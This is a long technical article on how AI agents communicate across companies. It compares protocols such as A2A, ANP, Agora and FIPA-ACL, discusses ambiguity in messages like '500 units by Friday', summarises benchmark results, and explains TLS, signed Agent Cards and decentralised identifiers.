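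Communication theory explains the difference. The number of bits needed to send a whole table of 64 yes-or-no entries grows in proportion to the table's length, while naming one of 64 codes takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1. Asking first doesn't help if everyone knows the code from the start, and both methods scored 100 out of 100 in that case. It also didn't help when Chu and Shen packed four entries into each character, because the full table then fitted into the message. Both methods answered all 50 sampled cases correctly.

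A2A allows either approach, but asking takes more computation. In the repair-manual test, the larger Qwen model processed an average of 12,203 tokens per case when the code came first, compared with 4,680 when it didn't, because putting the code first took three model calls instead of one.

The method also depends on the first agent sending its question. Gemma left the code out in 32 of 50 exchanges, and in 31 of these it sent an empty but valid message. It answered 35 cases correctly, compared with 37 when it didn't ask first. Its answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the matching row arrived.

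The smaller Qwen model omitted the code much less often. It still made 18 errors across the two methods in which agents took turns, all in cases where the code never arrived, and it gave 17 of these wrong answers with complete certainty. A receiving agent may not notice that something is missing, so a rule that rejects any request without a code would be safer than relying on the agent to ask for it.

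A badly designed rule can cause omissions too. In one version of the connector test, agents took turns, and the instructions advised the first agent to send at most two facts, although three mattered. With the larger Qwen model, the temperature requirement was missing from 40 of 60 conversations, and the score fell from 60 to 53.

An agent can receive a complete message and still answer incorrectly. Chu and Shen sent the larger Qwen model a compressed table with 1,024 entries, which arrived in full along with the code. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When they let it use up to eight times as many tokens to reason about the same messages, it answered all 25 correctly, though three corrected errors is a small sample.

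The tasks were artificial, the models were small, and all the agents in each test ran on the same model. The loss in the connector example is mathematical and would affect any model, but the error rates of Gemma and Qwen might not carry over to others. Chu and Shen also cite HiddenBench, a benchmark by Li, Naito and Shirado that covers 15 models. Groups whose members held different facts reached 30.1% accuracy, while a single agent with all the facts reached 80.7%. The gap shows how much accuracy a group can lose when its members have to communicate, but it doesn't separate facts that agents failed to send from facts they failed to use.

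### Four protocols on the same tasks

All of Chu and Shen's exchanges could run over A2A, which doesn't specify whether agents should send facts or probabilities. In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the protocol makes a difference by comparing A2A with IBM's ACP; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which emphasises identity and encryption; and Agora, which lets agents negotiate their own routines. They kept the model, instructions and tools the same and changed only the communication layer.

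The benchmark has four scenarios. In the first, a planner sets up a team of agents to answer questions about documents from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. In the second, a coordinator distributes 1,000 requests among four agents. In the third, eight agents pass questions around a ring while the researchers shut down three of them every two minutes and later let them rejoin. The fourth tests the security of connections in a medical setting. ANP and Agora offered all five protections that Du and colleagues looked for, and A2A and ACP offered three.

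| Protocol | Document tasks: average successes | Document tasks: quality (1–5) | Request queue: mean time | Shutdowns: answers found before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 2.51 | 9.70 s | 14.74% and 14.57% |
| ACP | 5.25 | 2.27 | 9.66 s | 14.76% and 13.64% |
| ANP | 7.28 | 2.14 | 11.36 s | 14.88% and 12.94% |
| Agora | 6.27 | 2.33 | 13.14 s | 14.91% and 12.12% |

A2A had 27.6% more successes on the document tasks than ANP, the runner-up. Du and colleagues attribute this to A2A's light messages and to its Agent Cards, which made it easy for the planner to match agents to roles. Light messages cannot be the whole explanation, because ACP was just as fast as A2A in the queue test but had the fewest successes on the document tasks. The published averages for these tasks also have no confidence intervals. Du and colleagues did not sort the failed answers by cause, so these scores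 cannot show whether agents misunderstood each other more often under ACP.

The queue results are clearer. ANP and Agora were reliably slower than ACP and A2A, while the difference between ACP and A2A was within the range of chance. Converting messages into the right format added very little to the delay. With four agents, conversion took 4 milliseconds per message under Agora, the slowest protocol, and Agora's average request took almost 3.5 seconds longer than ACP's. Du and colleagues point to setting up and maintaining sessions under ANP, and to an extra step under Agora for choosing a routine.

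After the shutdowns, A2A found answers at 98.9% of its earlier rate, compared with 81.3% for Agora. All four systems recovered in about eight seconds. Du and colleagues explain that A2A agents could resume work as soon as they restarted because they had no session to restore. The rate of answers found is a loose measure of whether messages still get through, and the researchers warn against treating it as a measure of accuracy. The results support the view that a protocol can reduce delivery failures.

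The benchmark is less informative about whether agents interpret terms the same way. Its main experiments used a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and in the document tasks one planner assigned every agent's role. Agents that share a plan have little opportunity to disagree about whether a "unit" is a bracket or a carton.

Du and colleagues also built a router that can use different protocols for different parts of a system and translate between them. The translation moves information between the protocols' fields without changing the content, so an ambiguous quantity like "500 units" would stay ambiguous.

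*Agent Mars* (2026), a simulation of a settlement on Mars, tested a similar arrangement, in which groups of agents used different protocols with a translator between them. The failure measure fell from 0.10 to 0.01 in an emergency scenario and from 0.05 to 0.01 in daily operations, but stayed at 0.01 in many other scenarios. Translation usually added one or two messages. These aggregate figures don't separate misunderstandings from other failures, but they suggest that the way agents communicate can affect failures as well as speed.

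### Protocol cost and implementation cost

A comparison of protocols also compares the software that implements them. In *The Cost of a Hop*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of protocol and software when they tested A2A against the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), an Ecma International standard that relies mainly on ordinary language. They ran two independent implementations of A2A, the official software kit and a library called Python-A2A. They also tested the official kit with connection caching, so that it didn't have to set up each connection afresh.

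In their workflow, one agent receives a transcribed question, a second picks relevant communities on Reddit, and a third searches them. The researchers timed how long it took to create each message, connect to the next agent and send it. The table shows average times for the step from the second agent to the third, over 19 questions with five runs each.

| Implementation | Connecting, Apple M1 | Total, Apple M1 | Connecting, Apple M3 Pro | Total, Apple M3 Pro |
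|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLIP | 2.56 ms | 7.24 ms | 2.64 ms | 7.55 ms |
| A2A, official kit | 62.71 ms | 69.10 ms | 25.87 ms | 31.51 ms |
| A2A, official kit with caching | 0.70 ms | 19.93 ms | 0.44 ms | 9.60 ms |
| A2A, Python-A2A | 7.36 ms | 30.84 ms | 11.92 ms | 35.21 ms |

On the older M1 computer, the official A2A kit took more than nine times as long as NLIP. Almost all of the difference came from connecting, which for A2A includes fetching the Agent Card. Creating a message never took more than 0.15 milliseconds, so A2A's structured format did not cause the delay.

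Much of the gap comes from the software. Python-A2A, which follows the same protocol as the official kit, took less than half as long on the M1 but slightly longer on the M3 Pro. Caching removed nearly all of the connection time but made sending slower, especially on the M1, and Sinha and colleagues could not explain why. In a larger test with 200 questions on the M3 Pro, A2A with caching took 9.00 milliseconds on one of the two steps, and NLIP took 10.49 milliseconds.

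These delays hardly matter when a language model does substantial work. The complete workflow took about 778 milliseconds with NLIP, 781 with Python-A2A and 859 with the official kit. The difference would matter more in a system that passes many small messages between agents.

Sinha and colleagues ran one request at a time in a single workflow, using version 0.3.23 of the official kit, which predates A2A 1.0. They measured only time, so an agent could search the wrong Reddit community and still get an excellent score. They thank the NLIP working group in their acknowledgements, and two of them appear to have co-written a paper presenting the NLIP standard, so an independent replication would be valuable.

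### Agents from different companies

None of these experiments paired agents that separate companies had built independently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) comes closest, giving each agent its own principal, along with documents, credentials and instructions that the others cannot see. No agent can complete the task alone. The agents run in isolated environments and communicate through a central hub, using MCP tools that include a directory of the other agents and their advertised abilities.

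The researchers can change the scenario, protocol, model or harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) while holding the rest constant, so they can test whether a failure disappears when only the protocol changes. They aim to locate failures in particular parts of a system and do not claim to establish general causes. The design differs from real trade, where each company writes its own agent's instructions without knowing the other's.

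That difference could make the existing figures too low or too high. Agents from one research team tend to share vocabulary and assumptions, so experiments may understate how often companies' agents would misread each other's units or deadlines. But researchers also choose tasks hard enough to produce failures, while many real orders are repeat purchases with a part number and a standard pack size.

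A company can't find out how often agents misunderstand each other by testing only its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an organisation can't accurately simulate other organisations' agents because it can't see how they work. The paper suggests a shared testing ground where organisations could enter their own agents. Testers there could give a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent an order for "500 units by Friday", wait until A2A reports the task as completed, and compare the quantity, unit and delivery time each agent has recorded. Repeating the test with different protocols, and with and without a required unit field, would show how much each protocol and the required field reduce misunderstanding.

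## Do shared message formats give agents shared meaning?

Software parses a message by splitting it into the fields that the format defines and checking that each one holds the right type of value. It understands the message if it acts on it as the sender intended. The agents in Tokyo and São Paulo share the meaning of "500 units by Friday" if they would agree, for every possible delivery, on whether it fulfils the order. If 6,000 brackets arrived on Saturday morning Tokyo time, the supplier's agent would count the order as fulfilled and the buyer's agent would not, although both parsed the same message.

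*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults that a well-formed message can have. A word in it may have several meanings, or the message may omit something the receiver needs, as "book a ticket to New York" omits the airport, date and class. The bracket order has both faults, because its unit is ambiguous and its deadline is incomplete.

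### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

Researchers tried to standardise meaning long before language models. One attempt, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), came from an effort by the US defence research agency ARPA to let programs share knowledge. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, by Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, describes it as both a message format and a protocol for handling messages. Each KQML message begins with a word for what the sender is doing, such as `tell`. This draws on the idea of a speech act in the philosophy of language, which is something a person does by speaking, such as promising or ordering.

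KQML treats every agent as if it had a database of what it knows. An agent sends a `tell` message to report an entry in its own database and a query to request one from the receiver's. Developers interpreted these rules differently, and KQML split into dialects that agents from other projects could not read correctly.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body in Geneva, tried to prevent such dialects with formal definitions. Its agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, drew on an earlier language from France Télécom called Arcol. The library of message types that FIPA (2002) published contains 22 acts, including `inform`, `request`, `propose` and `agree`. In this language, the bracket order might look like this:

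```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name buyer)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name supplier))
  :content "((action (agent-identifier :name supplier)
              (deliver B-12 500)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology parts-trade
  :reply-with order-1)
```

The `:language` field names the logical notation of the content. The `:ontology` field names the vocabulary from which terms such as `deliver` come. An ontology is a formal description of the things in a domain and the relations between them.

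FIPA defined the acts themselves by what the sender believes and intends. Suppose the supplier's agent, s, answers the buyer's agent, b, with `agree`. Let α stand for "s intends to deliver once the agreed conditions hold". The definition then has a precondition and an intended effect:

Precondition: B_s α ∧ ¬B_s (Bif_b α ∨ Uif_b α)

Intended effect: B_b α

B_s α means that s believes α. Bif_b α means that b believes either that α is true or that it is false, and Uif_b α means that b considers one of these more likely but isn't sure. The supplier's agent may therefore send `agree` only if it believes that it intends to deliver and doesn't think the buyer's agent already has a view about that intention. It sends the message so that the buyer's agent will come to believe that the supplier's agent intends to deliver.

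This defines what it means to agree, but the ontology must define what "500" counts. Fleming and colleagues call the `:ontology` field merely a label. It helped agents that already shared a vocabulary, but FIPA-ACL had no procedure for reconciling different vocabularies. Fleming and colleagues also blame the language's failure on the burden of FIPA's formal notation.

The only act FIPA required every compliant agent to support was `not-understood`, which an agent sends when it cannot make sense of a message it received. A supplier's agent that mistook 500 for a number of cartons, and detected no problem, would have had no reason to send it.

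### Singh's objection

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, raised a more basic objection in 1998. He argued that a standard is useful only if someone can test whether an agent complies with it, and an outsider can't test a rule about an agent's beliefs. If the supplier's agent sends `inform` to report that the brackets are in stock, a tester would have to find out whether the agent believes this. Most programs have no list of beliefs to look up, and even two programs with identical lists might behave so differently that nobody could tell whether they believed the same things. In practice, an agent would be considered compliant if its developer's documentation said so, and Singh did not count that as a test.

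The objection applies at least as strongly to agents built on language models, which have no readable list of beliefs either. A2A adds another obstacle by letting agents hide their internal workings.

Singh also thought the definitions demanded too much. Arcol required agents to be sincere and cooperative, which no buyer can assume in a negotiation. It also barred an agent from telling another something it thought the other already believed, so an agent could not close a deal by repeating the price. FIPA's 2002 library keeps this restriction, as the precondition for `agree` shows. The library has a `confirm` act, but only for a receiver who is unsure. A buyer's agent that wrongly assumed the supplier had understood could not have added "so that is 500 single brackets", which would have exposed the carton mistake.

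Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Auctions already work this way, because a bidder owes the price whether or not they meant to buy. In his scheme, agents take on roles that carry obligations. A seller might have to answer requests for a quote, give every buyer the same price within a set period, and honour a quote if the buyer accepts in time. A tester can check whether agents meet these obligations from the messages alone, so vendors can keep their code secret.

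An outsider can use such a record to establish who broke a promise, but only if it is clear what was promised. If the supplier's agent promises "500 units", the record does not show whether it owes 500 brackets or 6,000. A signature would make the promise harder to deny but would not define the unit. Singh accepted that different trades would need their own dialects and asked only that the designers of those dialects publish the rules. He expected the strongest standards to come from markets that used agents heavily.

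### What 18 current protocols support

Newer protocols have mostly dropped the formal theory of beliefs. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey from April 2026, examined what 18 of them offer instead. They sorted the protocols' features into three layers, with three criteria each:

- The communication layer covers transport, streaming and security.
- The syntactic layer covers schemas, the lifecycle of a task or session, and error handling.
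- The semantic layer covers clarification, shared context and verification that an action preserves the intended meaning.

Yuan and colleagues give thirteen protocols full marks for transport but only three for clarification: A2A, Agora and the lesser-known PXP. They conclude that most protocols standardise how agents connect and structure messages but give little support for resolving ambiguity. Their scores for context are better than this conclusion suggests, with eight protocols receiving full marks, compared with five for error handling. Support is weakest for clarification, where ten protocols offer little or nothing.

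| Protocol | Clarification | Context | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| IBM's ACP | Little or none | Partial | Little or none |
| ANP | Little or none | Full | Full |
| A2A | Full | Full | Partial |
| Agora | Full | Full | Full |

Yuan and colleagues based the scores mainly on specifications and stated design goals and warn against reading them as a ranking. MCP's score also predates its July 2026 revision, which lets a server respond to a tool call with questions.

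A2A's full mark for clarification is hard to reconcile with another passage of the survey. Yuan and colleagues use the request "Book a flight to Springfield", which could mean the city in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts. Early in the survey, they write that protocols like MCP and A2A do not "specify how agents should negotiate meaning when ambiguity arises". Later, they include a diagram of two A2A agents resolving the Springfield ambiguity before booking, and they explain that a receiving agent can ask a question to confirm what the sender wants.

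The two passages are compatible only if "can" means that the protocol lets an agent ask a question. A2A does this through the `INPUT_REQUIRED` state, which the survey omits from its list of A2A task states even though it is the best argument for the high mark. But the remote agent has to detect the problem first. If the supplier's catalogue lists everything by the carton, its agent may detect no ambiguity in "500 units". It could then price 500 cartons, return the quote and mark the task `COMPLETED` without breaking any A2A rule.

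A2A also doesn't require the clarifying question to name the unclear term or its possible meanings. Yuan and colleagues have a middle mark for support that is partial or depends on the implementation, and that mark would describe A2A's support for clarification more accurately.

Developers who need more than this have to add it themselves, in instructions to the model or in adapters between systems. Yuan and colleagues warn that the hidden work of maintaining these additions builds up. For example, the manufacturer's developers could tell their agent that this supplier sells in cartons, but that instruction would be useless or even harmful with the next supplier.

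### Agreeing on a context before work starts

Fleming and colleagues at Cisco want to build this agreement into the protocols. They propose two new layers above the web's existing ones. The lower layer standardises message envelopes and types, and brings back acts such as `REQUEST`, `PROPOSE` and `REFUSE`. The upper layer handles meaning through a shared context, which is a machine-readable definition of a domain's terms and the details each task requires. Each context has a name and a version number.

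For the bracket order, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The buyer's agent lists the contexts it supports, such as `travel:v2.1` and `parts-trade:v1.0`.
2. The supplier's agent selects one that it also supports, `parts-trade:v1.0`.
3. The buyer's agent locks the choice, and from then on both sides check the content of their messages against this context.
4. The buyer's software matches the request to the fields in the context. The item code and the number 500 fit. "Units" could mean either of the permitted values, "piece" and "carton", so the software marks that field as ambiguous. It marks the time zone as missing.
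5. The software sends a formal query about each unresolved field instead of guessing.

FIPA-ACL only let agents name an ontology, whereas steps 1 to 3 let them find one they share. Step 5 then requires a query once the software has found a gap. The procedure fails if the agents share no context. It also fails if the context has no field for the unit, because then nothing prompts the query.

Fleming and colleagues tested the last two steps against free text in a revised version of their paper. They used 2,002 general-knowledge questions, some clear and some with several valid readings, and 330 flight-booking requests, 57 of which left the choice of airline open. One method had the agent answer without asking anything. Another let it ask a question in ordinary language first. The third checked the request field by field and sent a query about anything ambiguous or missing. The table shows the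 percentage of correct answers with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and with Gemma, a weaker model.

| Requests | Model | Guess | Free-text question | Field-by-field check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Ambiguous questions | Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Clear questions | Claude Sonnet | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Clear questions | Gemma | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flights, airline open | Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
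| Flights, airline open | Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |
| Other flights | Claude Sonnet | 23% | 33% | 66% |
| Other flights | Gemma | 29% | 52% | 86% |

On ambiguous requests, the field-by-field check beat free-text questions by 5 to 13 percentage points. It also needed one model call per flight request, while free text needed two or three. On clear questions it had no advantage, and Claude Sonnet did slightly better with free text.

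Fleming and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet but withheld the list of possible values, to see whether the vocabulary helped. On a sample of 300 general-knowledge questions, accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 51% to 35%, little better than the 33% for guessing. Accuracy on the flights where the airline was left open stayed at 72%. A model can notice that a customer hasn't chosen an airline without knowing which airlines are available, but it has more trouble noticing that a question has a second reading without being told what that reading is.

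The bracket order contains one problem of each kind. An agent with a field for the time zone can easily see that the buyer left it out, but it can see that "units" is ambiguous only if it knows that this supplier sells by the carton.

The experiment's design favoured asking questions, because a program that always had the right answer replied to every question. Fleming and colleagues ran each test only once, on a single flight-booking service. They also supplied the context in advance and did not test the handshake, so the results don't show how often agents from two companies would find a context that both support.

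### Protocols that agents write themselves

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, a protocol in which agents write their shared context themselves. They negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of a message format and what its fields mean. The document's identifier is its hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters the text.

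In their demonstration, an agent for a London tour company requested forecasts from a weather agent. The two ran on different models, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and began in ordinary language. The tour agent then proposed a format with fields for date, location, temperature, precipitation and weather condition, but gave no units. The weather agent specified temperature in degrees Celsius, precipitation in millimetres, dates in year-month-day order, and one of four words for the condition. The tour agent accepted, and each agent wrote a short program for its side of the exchange. After that, neither needed a language model to send or answer a query.

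The negotiation added units that were missing from the first proposal, but it left some ambiguities. The finished document doesn't specify whether the temperature is the day's high or its average. Its sample reply combines 5 millimetres of precipitation with the condition "cloudy", although "rainy" was available. The tour company wanted warnings of heavy rain, so it would need to know which of the two fields to rely on.

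For the bracket order, the agents could write a document in which `quantity` counts single brackets and `deliver_by` includes a time zone. Later orders would carry the document's hash and download address, so the supplier's agent could fetch the text and check that it was the right version. A matching hash proves that both agents have the same text, but they may still interpret it differently. If the document defines `quantity` only as "the number of units", the buyer's program may count brackets while the supplier's counts cartons. The programs would then repeat the mistake with every order, and no language model would process the messages again unless something failed.

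Agora also uses ordinary language for rare exchanges and structured messages for frequent ones. In a larger demonstration, an agent looked for an existing document after three exchanges with the same service and negotiated a new one after five. A first order to a new supplier would therefore be sent in ordinary language, when the two sides know least about each other. In trade, requiring a document for any order above a certain value would make more sense.

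Marro and colleagues measured how much money Agora saves but not how many misunderstandings it prevents. At 2024 prices, negotiating the weather format and writing the programs cost the agents 4.3 cents, while an average exchange in ordinary language cost 2 cents. The agents therefore saved money overall from the third query. In the larger demonstration, 100 agents handled 1,000 queries for $7.67, compared with $36.23 in ordinary language.

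Some agents in that network independently wrote similar documents for the same task, and the sender then chose which one to use. KQML's dialects also developed separately, but Agora's agents can at least download a document they don't know.

### Vocabularies for a whole trade

A trade can also define its terms once for everyone. Marro and colleagues cite Open Banking, which has a fixed schema for banking data that developers can implement easily but that covers little else. Yuan and colleagues list what a message needs so that software can check more than its shape, including units, fixed lists of permitted values, identifiers, and times with time zones. With such a vocabulary, the bracket order could read:

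```json
{
  "item": "supplier-catalogue:B-12",
  "quantity": 500,
  "unit": "piece",
  "arrive_by": "2026-10-09T17:00:00+09:00"
}
```

The item code now shows whose catalogue it comes from, which matters if the manufacturer uses "B-12" for a different part. The deadline is 5 p.m. on Friday, Tokyo time, which the supplier's agent can convert to 5 a.m. on Friday in São Paulo. The name `arrive_by` makes clear that the delivery must arrive by then, not just leave the warehouse.

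Stating the unit also reveals that the supplier cannot fill the order with whole cartons, because 500 is not a multiple of twelve. Forty-one cartons contain 492 brackets, and 42 contain 504. According to Yuan and colleagues, software that translates between vocabularies should ask for clarification, or refer the matter to a person, when a conversion is ambiguous or loses information. Here, it should ask whether the buyer will accept 504 brackets for 4,032 dollars.

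The drawback of shared ontologies is the work they require. Yuan and colleagues report that earlier ontology-based systems were complex and hard to maintain, and Marro and colleagues point out that developers must program their agents to interpret each ontology. A vocabulary with a dozen fields would take less work, and a trade could publish it as an A2A extension that agents mark as required. But a manufacturer that also buys insurance and cloud storage would need a separate vocabulary for each.

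### Can language models do without an ontology?

Much of this work may be unnecessary if language models can infer what a sender means. Marro and colleagues argue that models trained on large amounts of text seem to develop an implicit understanding of many concepts, whatever their internal design. Two models from different developers could then communicate without a written vocabulary. A supplier's agent that knows the buyer's past orders and budget could probably work out that 500 units means 500 brackets. Fleming and colleagues' results partly support this view, since the formal context did not improve answers to clear questions.

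When Claude Sonnet was free to ask for clarification in the experiment, it averaged only 1.10 calls per ambiguous general-knowledge question. If each request took one extra call, it asked about one time in ten. Gemma averaged 1.31 calls on ambiguous questions and 1.24 on clear ones, so it asked more often, but almost as often about clear questions as ambiguous ones. Newer models may do better, but the experiment suggests that a model can choose one of two readings and answer fluently without detecting the ambiguity.

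Context doesn't always expose a wrong guess. In the original order, the quote of 48,000 dollars should alert the buyer's agent because it far exceeds the limit of 5,000. But suppose the manufacturer wanted only 50 brackets, for 400 dollars. Fifty cartons would cost 4,800 dollars, which is within the limit, so the buyer's agent might accept the quote.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue more radically that agents shouldn't rely on ordinary language. A model represents its state as long lists of numbers, which it has to compress into words to write a message. Different states can produce the same words, so the receiver cannot recover the sender's exact state. They expect the resulting errors to build up over a conversation. They argue that MCP and A2A don't solve the problem because agents still use human language inside the structured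 messages. They call for models trained from the start to coordinate with each other.

Zhou and colleagues support this with theory and other researchers' findings, not with an experiment of their own. The loss they describe is real but often harmless. "Five hundred single brackets" omits almost everything about the sender's internal state, but the supplier still learns how much to send. A typed message compresses that state too, so the argument doesn't favour JSON over prose. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that human language lets people read and supervise what agents tell each other. Companies would need a readable record to settle a dispute over an order.

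Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, argue for more formality. They warn that agents' models of the world will drift apart if each agent keeps its own, so they want all agents to work from one explicit model of the relevant entities, relations, states, permitted actions and rules. They limit the proposal to domains with stable concepts, clear rules and shareable information, such as enterprises and financial systems, and consider it unsuitable for exploratory or creative work. They offer no experiment but present their own platform, Ontobox, as an example of the approach.

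Supply chains have the stable concepts that Mantsivoda and Gavrilina require. A manufacturer could give all its own agents one model of its stock and orders, but separate companies keep much of that information from each other. They can more realistically share definitions for the few fields where a misreading is expensive and easy to miss, such as quantities, units, currencies and deadlines, and leave the rest to free text. An outsider could also check a delivery against those fields without knowing what either agent believed.

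## How does an agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

A buyer's agent can specify 500 single brackets and still send the order to a fraudster. Before it accepts a quote, it needs evidence that it has reached the supplier's server and that the supplier issued the Agent Card it read. A service that receives a request needs evidence that the requesting agent is allowed to use it and acts for the manufacturer. A separate mechanism supports each of these four claims, and each mechanism leaves some questions unanswered.

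| Claim | Usual mechanism | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This server controls this address | TLS certificate | Whether the address belongs to the company the buyer has in mind |
| This company issued this card | Signed Agent Card | Whether the signing key belongs to the company |
| This agent may use this resource | OAuth access token | Whether the agent presenting the token is the one that obtained it |
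| This agent acts for this principal | Delegation token | Whether the principal would approve this particular action |

Of these, A2A defines only the signed card. For the rest, the A2A Protocol specification treats agents as ordinary business software and relies on existing web security.

### Control of a web address

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts connections to web addresses that begin with `https`. To get a certificate for `agents.supplier.example`, the supplier must prove to a certificate authority that it controls that domain. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose certificates they accept. Whenever a client connects, the server proves that it holds the private key for its certificate.

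A2A requires encryption in production and recommends that clients check the server's certificate. This check works well against someone who intercepts the connection, but it doesn't help if the buyer's agent starts from the wrong address, because a fraudster who registers `supplier-brackets.example` can get a valid certificate for it.

The certificate usually identifies only the server, so the client agent needs credentials of its own. Under the A2A specification, the client checks the server's certificate, and the server checks the client's credentials by whatever method its card declares. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) instead describes A2A as using the authorization standard OAuth for mutual authentication between agents.

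Names inside messages are much weaker evidence. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), MCP clients and servers should now identify themselves in every request and result. The sender fills in these names, so they are useful in a log but don't prove who sent the message.

### How a company signs an Agent Card

A client reads the Agent Card before it has any reason to trust the agent. *Card Signing*, a guide for users of the AG2 agent software, explains that an altered or substituted card can send the client's requests to another host, remove a requirement to authenticate, or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. TLS protects a card on its way from the supplier's own server. A signature also protects copies that reach the client by another route, such as a catalogue of agents or a platform that stores its customers' cards.

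A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The software signs an exact sequence of bytes, and this is awkward for JSON because the same card can be written in many ways. Here is a shortened card for the supplier's agent:

```json
{
  "name": "Parts Sales Agent",
  "description": "Quotes and sells metal brackets",
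  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ]
}
```

Another program could list `description` before `name` or use different spacing without changing the card's content. The documentation of Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for A2A, gives a practical case: common JSON tools in the programming languages Rust and Python order fields differently, which would make signatures fail when one program checks the other's card. A2A therefore requires a canonical form, which sorts the fields by name and removes unnecessary spaces:

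```json
{"description":"Quotes and sells metal brackets","name":"Parts Sales Agent","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://agents.supplier.example/a2a"}]}
```

The supplier and the buyer then proceed as follows:

1. The supplier's software takes the card without its `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself, and puts the rest into canonical form.
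2. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header may also give a web address, called `jku`, where clients can download the public key.
3. It encodes the header and the card as text, joins them with a full stop, and signs the result with the private key.
4. The supplier adds the signature and header to the card and publishes the public key.
5. The buyer's agent obtains the public key, removes the `signatures` field from the card it received, rebuilds the canonical form, and checks the signature against it.

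Fields with default values complicate the process. In the specification's example, an empty list of extensions is removed from the canonical form, but `"streaming": false` stays because the developer set that optional field explicitly. The instruction in the specification's shorter checklist for verifying a card is just to remove properties with default values. A developer who followed this literally would delete `"streaming": false`, and a genuine card would fail the check.

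### What happens when one character changes

Suppose an attacker changes the address in a stored copy of the card from `agents.supplier.example` to `agents.suppl1er.example`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter i. A person could easily miss the change, but the signature check would detect it, and an example with small numbers can show why.

RSA is one of the signature algorithms that the specification gives as an example. It treats the text's hash, which changes whenever the text does, as a number. Take a toy RSA key whose public part is the pair 3233 and 17 and whose private part is 2753. If the hash of the genuine header and card is 2790, the supplier calculates the signature like this:

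2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65

Here "mod 3233" means the remainder after dividing by 3233. The buyer's agent receives the card with the signature 65 and uses the public key to reverse the calculation:

65^17 mod 3233 = 2790

The agent also hashes the card it received. If nobody has altered the card, the hash is also 2790 and the signature is valid. The card with the altered address might have the hash 1114, which doesn't match, so the agent should reject it.

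To get the altered card accepted, the attacker would need a number that gives 1114 when raised to the 17th power. With this toy key, they could try all 3,233 possibilities. Real keys are so large that nobody knows a practical way to find such a number without the private key.

An easier attack is to delete the signature. Signing is optional in A2A 1.0, so an unsigned card is still valid. Under the specification, clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but they don't have to. In AG2's software, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately. A signature therefore protects the buyer only if the buyer's agent checks it and refuses unsigned cards from this supplier.

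### A valid signature from the wrong key

A fraudster can also write a new card, name the São Paulo supplier as the provider, and sign it with their own key. The card's header gives the fraudster's web address as the source of the public key. A client that downloads the key from there gets one that matches the signature, so every step of the check succeeds. The specification recommends fetching keys over HTTPS, but HTTPS shows only that the key came from the fraudster's server.

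The buyer's agent needs some other reason to connect the key with the supplier. The specification allows clients to store keys, so the manufacturer could obtain the key when its staff set up the supplier's account and keep it for later orders. It could accept only keys published under a domain named in its contract with the supplier. It could also rely on a third party, such as a trade association, to confirm which key belongs to which member. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post on the site of the software company API7, likewise says that companies running agents have to decide whose signatures to accept, where to get the keys, and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card, in addition to checking the mathematics.

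When a supplier replaces its key, a stored copy of the old key can't verify cards signed only with the new one. A card may carry several signatures to cover the changeover. Bernstein, a program that coordinates software agents, publishes its previous key alongside the new one for 24 hours by default.

Bernstein serves the card and the verification keys from the same host, so an attacker who takes over that host can replace both. For a buyer who downloads the card directly, the signature adds little to the TLS certificate. The signature is more useful to someone who got the card elsewhere and fetches the key from the original host.

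Bernstein also publishes its card at `/.well-known/agent.json`. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that A2A moved the standard location to `/.well-known/agent-card.json` with version 0.3, in July 2025. A client that looks only in the new location would not find Bernstein's card and so could not verify it.

### Decentralised identifiers and the Agent Network Protocol

Signed Agent Cards help a client check a remote agent. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) also lets a service check the client agent's identity without having issued it an account. ANP uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* specifies how a DID is written and how software uses it to find a document about its subject. Version 1.1 is a candidate recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites developers to implement a specification before it becomes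 final.

There are many DID methods, each with its own way of finding the document. ANP has a method called `did:wba`, which a draft from a W3C community group adopts for agents. Such groups are open to anyone, and their drafts are not W3C standards. In the draft's example, the identifier is

`did:wba:agent.example.com:alice`

and the document is at

`https://agent.example.com/alice/did.json`

The document contains the agent's public key. If the buyer's agent had an identifier of this kind, its first request to the supplier would work like this:

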